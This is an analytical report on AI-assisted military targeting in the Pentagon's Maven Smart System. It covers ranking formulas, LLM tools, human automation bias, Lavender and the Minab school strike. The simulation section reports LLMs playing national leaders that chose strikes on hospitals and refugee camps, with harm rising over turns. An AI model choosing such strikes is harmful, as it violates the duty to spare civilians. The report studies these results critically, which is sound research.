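After an entry on the map is labelled "missile launcher", staff still have to decide whether to attack it, how soon and with what. Project Maven's managers paid too little attention to this work at first. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that the team had expected AI to succeed as soon as soldiers had it. According to Pirate Wires, the models could find cars and people, but soldiers were still sharing information through whiteboards, slides, paper, chat and email, and the models' output did not fit into that way of working. "The real issue is workflow," Stanley said. MSS therefore puts the steps that follow a detection into the same software as the map.

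### From a detection to a strike order

The table shows the steps in MSS for the launcher in the desert, from the yellow box to the damage report, and separates what the software does from what a person decides.

| Step | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks an object and proposes a label | Whether the label is right |
| Target nomination | Lists possible targets by type and ranks them | Whether to propose this one for attack |
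| Weapon matching | Proposes and ranks units, and drafts a course of action | Which unit and plan to use, after comparing time to strike, distance and fuel |
| Approval | Not publicly described | Whether the attack is lawful and worth making |
| Strike | Passes on the order | Whether to give the order |
| Assessment | Reviews damage reports and produces a new target list | What the strike achieved and whether to attack again |

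Less is known about approval than about any other step. CSIS's account of the Pentagon's demonstrations goes straight from choosing an aircraft to ordering the strike, so the table's entries for human decisions on nomination and approval are based on the general US targeting process. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before anyone issues a strike order.

A person makes every formal decision in the table, but in most rows that person is responding to something the software has already proposed or ranked. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, is therefore right about the formal decisions when he denies that AI picks the targets. He describes targeting as a process instead (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

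The last row matters because, according to Klare, the system can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. If a report wrongly records the launcher as destroyed, the launcher could drop off the next list without anyone deciding to ignore it.

### A worked example of ranking

The real weights that MSS gives to different factors are not public, and neither is the formula. An invented example shows why they matter. Suppose software scores each target from 0 to 1 on three things: its importance to the commander's aim, the certainty that it is what its label says, and the speed with which a unit could attack it. Target A is a suspected headquarters far from any aircraft. Target B is a confirmed launcher with an armed drone nearby. The software multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

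total = (importance × its weight) + (certainty × its weight) + (speed × its weight)

| | Importance | Certainty | Speed | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | **0.72** | 0.63 |
| Target B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | **0.74** |

The headquarters ranks first under the first set of weights and the launcher ranks first under the second, although neither target has changed. If certainty and speed split the remaining weight equally, the order flips when the weight on importance falls below about 0.53. An officer who sees only the finished list can't tell whether the headquarters came first by a wide margin or because someone set the weight on importance to 0.55 instead of 0.5.

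The right set of weights depends on the commander's aim. A commander trying to paralyse an enemy's leadership on the first night of a war might prefer the first, while one hunting launchers that move every half hour would probably want the second. As with a detection threshold, the choice is a military judgement, and a default that suited last month's campaign could keep directing staff to the wrong targets.

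The ranking depends on the formula as well as the weights. When scores are added, high importance can offset weak evidence. Under the first set of weights, a target C with an importance of 1, a speed of 1 and a certainty of only 0.1 scores 0.82 and ranks first, although its label is probably wrong. Multiplying importance by certainty instead would give C a score of 0.1 and A and B 0.45 each. Another remedy is to remove every target below a minimum certainty before ranking the rest, but this brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

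A staff officer using a spreadsheet could make the same mistakes, but could also see the weights and change them. Commanders can ask MSS for lists based on their own criteria, so they have some control over what the software ranks. It is less clear how much control they have over how it calculates "strategic importance".

### Matching weapons to targets

Choosing a weapon involves a similar trade-off, but with quantities that are easier to measure. A fighter 120 kilometres from the launcher might arrive in eight minutes, while an armed drone 50 kilometres away might take ten. The drone would come first in a list sorted by distance, and the fighter in one sorted by time. If the fighter has fuel for only five minutes over the launcher and staff need 15 minutes to find out who is near it, sorting by time would favour the aircraft that leaves them less time to check.

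It gets harder with several targets, because an aircraft can't be in two places at once. In this example, the figures are minutes to reach each launcher:

| | Launcher 1 | Launcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft X | 5 | 10 |
| Aircraft Y | 8 | 30 |

Suppose two aircraft, X and Y, must cover two launchers. If software assigns launcher 1 first and picks the aircraft that can get there soonest, X will arrive in five minutes, but Y will take 30 to reach launcher 2. Sending Y to launcher 1 and X to launcher 2 would cover both within ten minutes. Planners can work this out by hand for two launchers, but they need a computer for hundreds of targets. Software has its clearest advantage in this part of targeting, provided that its information about friendly forces is right.

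Time, distance and fuel are only examples of what a user can compare. Klare reports that Stanley has said MSS also proposes the direction of attack and the munitions. Those choices affect how many nearby people a strike might kill. A small missile from the drone could be much safer for a neighbouring house than a large bomb from the fighter. If the comparison omits expected civilian harm, the fighter and the drone will look closer in merit than they are.

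According to Stan, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. At 40 working hours a week, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of labour to four. This is a company's claim about its own product, and Sankar did not say which tasks "planning" includes. Other people may still spend many hours on nomination, legal review and approval. Four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds each, which is too short to study a match between a weapon and a target, so the planner must be accepting most of the software's matches or working on them in groups.

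The claim is at least consistent with the pace of the war. US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed.

### What language models add

Staff can also use a large language model (LLM) to query the data behind these lists. An officer might ask which missile batteries near the coast have moved since yesterday. An LLM assistant typically turns the question into a database search, runs it and writes up the results. If it searches within ten kilometres of the coast when the officer meant 50, the answer could omit the most important battery even if every statement in it is true. An ordinary map filter would display the ten-kilometre setting, but a written answer will mention it only if the designers have made the assistant explain how it interpreted the question.

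CSIS names three LLM tools in MSS, which run on Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Maven Threads lets people work with documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets staff build and test LLM-based functions without writing code, so a command could perhaps make its own tool for sorting reports. These descriptions come from unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, which also describe an LLM-powered policy library for deciding what intelligence the United States may share with allies. The documents are good evidence of what Palantir offers, but not of how well the tools work or how often anyone uses them.

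Much of the public evidence on how AI platforms propose courses of action also comes from Palantir. In a 2023 demonstration by the company, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives several possible plans and moves part of one forward in the same window. The demonstration illustrated features Palantir intended to build. In a March 2026 blog post, the company described assistants that answer questions about detections from other firms' models and suggest what to do next.

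Sean Batir, formerly the technology chief for Maven at NGA, told Manson that LLMs can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop responses. An anonymous NGA official told her that LLMs had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If those gains multiply, targeting would be 50 times faster, but the official gave no measurements.

An LLM that searches thousands of detections for patterns might find, for example, that fuel trucks visit a certain warehouse the evening before each missile launch. An analyst who saw the same trucks one image at a time could easily miss this. But searching for many patterns also turns up coincidences. If a model checks 1,000 possible patterns and each has a 1% chance of appearing by accident, about ten will appear even if none means anything. Staff who receive only the three most striking patterns would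 need to know how many others the model had checked, and whether those three also held in data it had not used.

Other US programmes use LLMs for more of the planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a prototype by Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. It is meant to draft operational plans and orders and to test courses of action in automated war games. Scale AI has also adapted Meta's Llama 3 for military planning, under the name Defense Llama. If such a system both drafts the plans and runs the war games that compare them, the same mistake could lead it to propose a plan and then to favour it.

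### Which models MSS uses now

MSS no longer uses Anthropic's Claude, because the Pentagon ordered the model's removal in March 2026 after its dispute with the company. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). About 90% of all the military's classified systems had moved by then. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a BBC story in Spanish, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools.

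The replacements include models from OpenAI and xAI, since Michael described what Maven users thought of both. Google's models and Nvidia's Nemotron are probably available too. According to Stan, Sankar listed all four companies in October, though he was speaking of the Pentagon in general, and said users who build AI applications choose among them. Nemotron is an open-weight model, so an organisation can download it and run it on its own computers. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says that a Palantir product for US agencies uses Nemotron, but does not connect it to MSS. Neither Michael nor Sankar said which versions MSS runs or what each model does.

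Users disagree about which model is best. Michael told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. During the phase-out, an IT contractor told Air Force Times that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Both could be right, because a model can be quick and inconsistent, and they may have meant different versions. Michael also had a policy to defend, and the contractor was complaining about extra work. A blind test of the models on the same intelligence questions would be more useful than either opinion.

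A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that changing the model is simple, but rebuilding what surrounds it is harder. An assistant depends on written instructions, database links and checks on the form of its answers, all of which engineers adjust to a particular model. After a change of model, the same question about missile batteries might produce a shorter list or a different order, even though the officer's interface looks the same.

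Scientific American also reported that the Pentagon was not using Claude for long autonomous tasks, although Claude was capable of them. Claude's successors may have a larger role, particularly now that users can build their own assistants. How independently a model acts matters when interpreting experiments, because some of the most worrying results come from models that act without a person in between.

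### Language models in simulated wars

Drinkall cites a 2025 Scale AI benchmark that used 400 expert-written crisis scenarios to measure LLMs' preferences on matters such as escalation and alliances. Also in 2025, Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. Refusal is a useful safeguard, but a model that refuses an order to bomb a hospital might still pick the hospital from a list of options.

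To test this kind of choice, Drinkall, of the Oxford Internet Institute, ran 90 simulations of an air conflict between six invented countries, all controlled by the same model in any one simulation. In each of 14 turns, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, so a simulation contained at most 252 actions. Fifteen of the options were strikes, with five each on military targets such as an airbase, dual-use targets such as a railway station, and civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp. After each turn, an LLM summarised events for all the countries. Drinkall ran every model 30 times, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East settings.

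| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian targets, which violates the legal duty to distinguish civilian from military objects. LLaMA-3.1 did so nearly four times as often as Gemini-2.5, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4o's average was not clearly different from either. The models attacked dual-use targets at similar rates. Such attacks can be lawful, depending on how the enemy uses the target and how much civilian harm would follow.

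Among simulations with any civilian strikes, the average number was about 5.2 for LLaMA-3.1, 4.5 for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Gemini-2.5. The models therefore differed mainly in how often a simulation had any civilian strikes, and much less in how many followed the first. Retaliation is one possible explanation for the similar averages, since every country read about the first strike in the next summary. The Gemini-2.5 figure is based on only about five simulations, so the similarity could be partly due to chance.

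The models' choices also became more harmful over time. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty score based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average score per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because the scores were fixed, the increase means that the models shifted towards kinds of target with higher casualty scores. The scores are not estimates of how many people real strikes would kill.

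Drinkall found little evidence of regional bias. Region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 made 82% more strikes on dual-use targets in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe, and LLaMA-3.1 made 48% more in Eastern Europe. The other regional comparisons of dual-use strikes showed no significant difference. Ten simulations for each model and region could easily miss a moderate bias, so this is not strong evidence that the models were unbiased.

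These rates are weak evidence of how often MSS would propose an unlawful strike. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, and MSS uses newer versions, which may have different instructions and training. The models in the experiment also played national leaders, some with aggressive aims, whereas an LLM in MSS helps staff who have their own orders and legal advisers. Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged violence. The experiment had no human comparison, so it can't show whether officers given the same menu would have done better.

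The differences between models are more relevant, because Pentagon users can now choose among several. Drinkall argues that choosing a model is in effect choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The ranking of Meta, OpenAI and Google has probably changed since the experiment, but there is no reason to expect their current models to all behave alike. The rise in harm over successive turns is also a reasonable warning for projects such as Thunderforge, in which models plan over many steps, but it is less relevant to an assistant that answers one question at a time.

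A more informative test would use the current models with the instructions they have in MSS, ask them to advise a commander, and give the same cases to human staff. The Pentagon would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier changed a model. The test would also need cases in which the information was wrong. In Drinkall's simulations, every hospital among the options was clearly identified as one. An LLM in MSS works from labels supplied by other software and people, so even a model that never chose a hospital in testing could rank one highly if it was labelled "command post".

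## The display and human judgement

Suppose an officer opens the entry for a hospital wrongly labelled "command post". The screen shows a symbol, a name and a position on a list. Designers have already chosen how bold the symbol is, which facts appear beside it and which button is nearest the cursor. Together, these choices can make it easier to accept the label than to question it.

### What the screen shows and leaves out

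A map that displayed everything in the platform would be unreadable, so designers and users hide most of it. An officer hunting launchers might switch off the layer that marks schools and hospitals, then forget to switch it back on. Other omissions start in the software's training. Kate Devitt, who studies AI and military ethics at the University of Queensland, warns about engineers who spend most of their time teaching software to classify military targets and little time teaching it to recognize protected objects. Their software will draw boxes around the trucks but leave the clinic beside them unmarked.

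Probasco reports that MSS also restricts data and arranges the screen according to a user's role or security clearance, which helps the United States share the system with allies. But one officer might see a launcher where a colleague with a lower clearance sees empty desert, and the colleague has no reason to ask about it unless the screen shows that something is hidden.

A display can also hide how uncertain its contents are. If the software draws the same yellow box around a detection that scored 0.61 and one that scored 0.99, an analyst will probably treat them alike. A target's position also becomes less certain as the detection ages. Ten minutes after it was last seen, a launcher that drives at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within five kilometres of where it was last seen, a circle of about 79 square kilometres. After 40 minutes the circle covers about 1,257 square kilometres,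 roughly the size of Los Angeles. Software could draw that circle and expand it over time. If it leaves a symbol at the last known position instead, the officer sees a more precise location than the data support. CSIS describes the boxes, the map and the comparison of strike options in MSS, but does not say whether users see confidence scores or the age of a detection.

The number of clicks needed to reject a flag is easy to overlook, but it can discourage analysts from disagreeing with the system. Take the detector from the earlier example that raised 240 flags, of which 100 were wrong. Suppose an analyst can accept a flag in five seconds, but rejecting one takes 45 because the analyst must choose a reason from a menu. Accepting every flag takes 20 minutes, while recording the right answer for each takes 87, not counting time spent looking at the images. A tired analyst therefore has a reason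 to agree with everything, since doing so saves more than an hour. Developers can use the reasons to improve the model, but they could let analysts reject a flag with one click and ask for reasons on only a small sample.

Leaving a system on its default settings can lead to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft and killed three people. The missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, and established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. Devitt argues more generally that layers of software can "nudge or coerce" operators into agreeing with an algorithm. Her argument is theoretical, and experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

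### Following a wrong prompt, or missing what has none

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. An analyst makes an error of commission by following a wrong prompt, such as confirming that a boxed water tanker is a launcher. Overlooking a real launcher because the software drew no box around it is an error of omission. Because people can miss what software does not flag, staff expectations about what Maven would flag are relevant to the strike on the school in Minab.

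People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Better software does not necessarily solve the problem, because people may check a reliable system less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model gets 10% of its labels wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, so 2% of labels end up wrong. Engineers then cut the model's error rate to 2%, but reviewers who rarely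 find a mistake become less careful and catch only 20%. The final error rate falls only from 2% to 1.6%, even though the model makes a fifth as many mistakes.

### The aircraft experiments

In a 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz and Kahn reported the largest test of these ideas in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had ten or seven seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most of these rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave advice, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they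 described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence that can come with a little knowledge. But changing an answer improves it when the advice is right, so these figures measure willingness to defer, which is only part of automation bias.

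Kahn and colleagues looked at mistakes directly. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
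| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures are more useful because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On this measure, wrong advice misled cadets about one time in 12 and the public almost one time in five. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%, but that whole range is below the public's rate.

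Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. The number of rounds casts doubt on this. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 rounds with advice. The analysis used 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who had the right answer, saw the AI confirm it and kept it would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer, and the 44% is not a reliable estimate of how often cadets rejected good advice.

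Cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. They did so nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues regard as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That reading is generous, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so cadets could not use the description to judge whether the advice in front of them was correct. Responding to real evidence of testing is sensible, but a supplier's unsupported assurance might have had the same effect.

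### Decisions to shoot

Deciding whether to kill someone is harder than identifying an aircraft. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Shereshevsky wrote with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, examines decisions to approve strikes. It appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, and Shereshevsky also describes the research in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

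In Shereshevsky's study, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was clearest when many bystanders might die, and it disappeared when participants were told more about the basis for the recommendation. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is one study with clear limits. His essay gives no figures for the size of the gap.

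The result is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they check its recommendations well. An officer could approve 70% of strikes recommended by an AI and 80% of those recommended by a colleague, and still be approving too many of both. To find out, researchers would need cases with known right answers, so they could count how often participants approved a bad strike. They would also need such cases to judge the effect of extra detail, since making officers more willing to accept a recommendation helps only if the recommendation is sound.

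Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested decisions that had right answers in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In 2024 they showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films in which a stranger approached a friendly soldier. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and were allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films had correct labels like those a computer-vision system produces, some had wrong labels, and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets decided correctly.

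Labels had plenty of room to improve the cadets' decisions. In the sharper version of one set of films, the statistical model implies that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera and should not have been shot. A correct label did not reliably stop them from shooting. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may explain why participants paid so little attention to the labels.

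With 81 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. In those same films, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but within the margin of error, the odds of a right decision could be anywhere from about a third lower than average to about a half higher.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what they would trust. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies the features of a hypothetical system to see which ones change people's answers. The officers' trust depended on the system's technical features, how the military would use it and who would oversee it. These officers were more senior than the cadets, but they only said what they would trust and did not have to catch a mistake.

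### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

Participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them from automation bias. To follow wrong advice, they had to abandon a judgement they had already made. A Maven user usually sees the yellow box and the object together, and so may never form an independent view.

The advice in those experiments was also wrong far more often than a good system's would be, and participants had no time to get used to a machine that was right for weeks on end, the condition Lyell and Coiera found most dangerous. But participants with seven seconds and an unfamiliar task had more reason to rely on advice than a trained analyst would. These differences have opposite effects, so the laboratory rates are a poor guide to rates in combat.

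The aircraft experiments did not test errors of omission, which are the hardest for staff to discover. Kahn and colleagues explain that participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

Surveys do not reproduce the fatigue of the twelfth hour of a night shift or the pressure from a commander who wants the next list immediately. Participants also know that researchers are watching, and they decide alone, whereas a headquarters may have a procedure that tells staff to accept any detection above a certain score. Kahn and colleagues note that if such a procedure led people to trust software more than its accuracy warranted, the fault would lie with the organisation, even if everyone followed orders perfectly.

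An exercise would be a better test than a survey. Organisers could hide launchers in images the model had not flagged, add false boxes to others, and count how many of each the staff caught late in a long shift.

### Training and better screens

The West Point results fit the idea that training helps, but they do not prove it. Cadets study military technology and AI, and they knew more about AI than the public sample did. But they were also better at the task before receiving any advice, and they took the test three years later than the public. The study had no comparison group of untrained cadets, so it cannot isolate the effect of the academy's teaching. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it most, so a one-hour introduction to MSS might make staff trust it more without teaching them when to doubt it.

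Interface design also affects how people respond to an AI's recommendations. National Intelligence University (2023) published an experiment in which an AI agent recommended settings for a user interface. People who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept the recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time. Experienced professionals were more accurate with agents that explained more, although they engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated ones. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a bad way to choose between two displays, because people can work better with a tool they like less.

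Explaining a model's output is not always enough to prevent misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. For the launcher in the desert, the analyst might see the image without a box and record what is there before the screen shows the model's answer. Doing this for every image would take too long, but a command could do it for a random sample and for every object that staff propose to attack.

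Experience can help as well. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps dismissed AI at first, and one told her team that it didn't work. They later used it, but switched algorithms off when their accuracy fell. This is closer to well-judged trust than anything in the experiments, because the soldiers responded to how well the software performed.

### Twenty people in place of 2,000

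The best-known evidence for MSS comes from the same corps. Its Scarlet Dragon series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now takes place three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War. Soldiers practise the whole targeting process, ending with live fire at practice targets. According to Probasco, about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of an Iraq-war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

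Probasco does not define "performance", but she reports that General Erik Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the project by "the efficiency of targeting". Cogbill, a general from the corps, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in 2024 that soldiers could pass a target digitally in under a minute. These are measures of staffing and speed, and Probasco gives no rate of wrong or missed targets for either group.

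CSIS quotes the comparison in support of MSS and concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The exercise result does not show this, though it may be true. Kahn and colleagues describe the result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco's hundredfold difference is in the number of people. Even that ratio may overstate the software's effect, because the count of 20 covers only the targeting cell. It leaves out the private-company engineers her team saw working beside the soldiers and the people who had built the models elsewhere.

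The organisers of an exercise know what each practice target is, so they could have measured accuracy fairly easily. If they did, publishing the results would answer the most important question about the comparison.

The exercises do show how little time a small team might have for each target. Suppose 20 reviewers had shared 1,000 targets, roughly the number that US forces struck in Iran on the first day of the war, and each had worked for 12 hours without a break. The real number of reviewers is not public, so the calculation is only an illustration:

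(20 reviewers × 12 hours × 60 minutes) / 1,000 targets = 14.4 minutes per target

| Situation | Time per target or decision |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 12 hours, 1,000 targets | 14.4 minutes |
| The same, with two people checking each target | 7.2 minutes |
| 20 people making 1,000 decisions in an hour | 72 seconds |

The last row uses the Army's ambition, reported by Probasco, of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. Those decisions include dismissing targets, which can be quick when an object is plainly a tractor. An officer with fourteen minutes can open the original image, look for a more recent one and check for a school next door, but an officer with 72 seconds can do little more than decide whether the label looks plausible.

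### Lavender

The most disputed account of hurried review concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to rate people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

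At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would also catch few of the likely mistakes. It could remove a woman the software had marked in error, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. Abraham's sources said the military had examined a sample and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

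The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also call the reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

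The rules may have required an independent examination even if some reviewers, under pressure, spent only 20 seconds on it. If commanders knowingly accepted a certain error rate, automation bias doesn't fully explain why reviewers approved names quickly. They may have been carrying out a policy, which a better display would not have changed.

A reader of Schneier on Security contrasted these reports with the reluctance that *Black Box Warfare* found among Israeli personnel. Both findings could be right, since participants in an experiment have no quota to meet and have not just lost friends in an attack.

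Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, developed Lavender, so hurried approval can happen without a private vendor. If Abraham's sources are right, approval was hurried because the list was long, the war moved fast and commanders accepted a brief check, and any army could combine these conditions with its own software.

### Tidy pictures and time to think

Suppliers also influence what officers expect of the software before they use it. Palantir's main video for TITAN, a truck-mounted station that processes intelligence for the US Army, shows desert, forest, tundra and one ruined urban area, all without people. An engineer explains the system while a cursor moves smoothly between menus and maps. Anduril's eight-minute film about Lattice, its software for directing drones and other systems, shows empty seas and mountains, and a former Navy pilot explains how one person could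 supervise many aircraft. In both films the software works, the targets are dots or symbols, and no civilian is in the way.

A close reading of these films can establish what two companies chose to show and what they left out, but not whether viewers came away believing war is orderly or whether officers who saw the films checked targets less carefully. To find out, researchers would have to ask viewers, or compare the work of people who had and had not seen the films. Advertisements for any product leave out the failures, and neither film is about MSS. Still, cadets in the aircraft experiment deferred more to an adviser after a single sentence about extensive testing, so a polished demonstration could plausibly have some effect.

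There is a good case that an orderly display helps people think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend "like 3 percent of our time actually analyzing" and the other 97% getting the data together. CSIS adds that some had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. This work left them little time for careful judgement. Cukor's figures are a rough recollection, and he has a stake in the project's reputation, but even if analysts spent 15% of their time on analysis, there was still a lot of time to recover.

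Analysts who spend 3% of a 12-hour shift on analysis have about 22 minutes for it. If a fused display cut data gathering to half the shift, they would have six hours. They could then spend almost 17 times as long on each target, but that gain would disappear if commanders asked for 17 times as many targets.

Shereshevsky fears that commanders will choose more targets. He imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that faster target production removes this restraint even when every target is labelled correctly. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban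 war would cause less destruction without the software. One remedy he discusses is to ban AI-assisted strikes that risk civilian harm unless the target is high-value, which would also leave reviewers with fewer targets to check.

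## The Minab school strike

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. One of them was a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Staff at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had used MSS to help prepare the target list. Officials have since leaked enough to trace most of the error's path from satellite images to the decision to attack.

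### The strike and its victims

The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and some of its pupils were officers' children. The news agency AP reconstructed the morning from interviews, videos and human rights reports. When bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Many pupils were still waiting at about 11:16, when a missile hit the school steps, according to an injured teacher quoted by Airwars (2026). Less than a minute later, a second missile hit the area around the prayer room, where staff had taken a group of pupils for safety.

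The public evidence points strongly to the United States. Just Security, a site on national security law, reports that investigators found a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base that day. Experts found missile fragments consistent with the same weapon, which no other country in the war is known to have. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reported that the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment pointed to US responsibility within a week. By 12 March the military had opened a formal investigation, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, attributed the deaths to a US "targeting error".

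The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, and President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us."

Estimates of the number killed vary, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission gave its own figure in September.

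| Deaths | Who gave the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 165 | NPR, carried by Michigan Public, in March | Civilians, many of them children |
| At least 175 | Turse, in March | Everyone killed at the school |
| 168 | Iranian state media, according to AP | Everyone killed |
| 182 | Iranian state media, according to Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| 156 | Minab's prosecutor, in April | 120 pupils, 35 adults and a foetus |
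| 157 to 168 | Airwars | At least 157 people identified by name, including 123 children |
| 157 | UN mission, according to EconoTimes | Includes 123 children |

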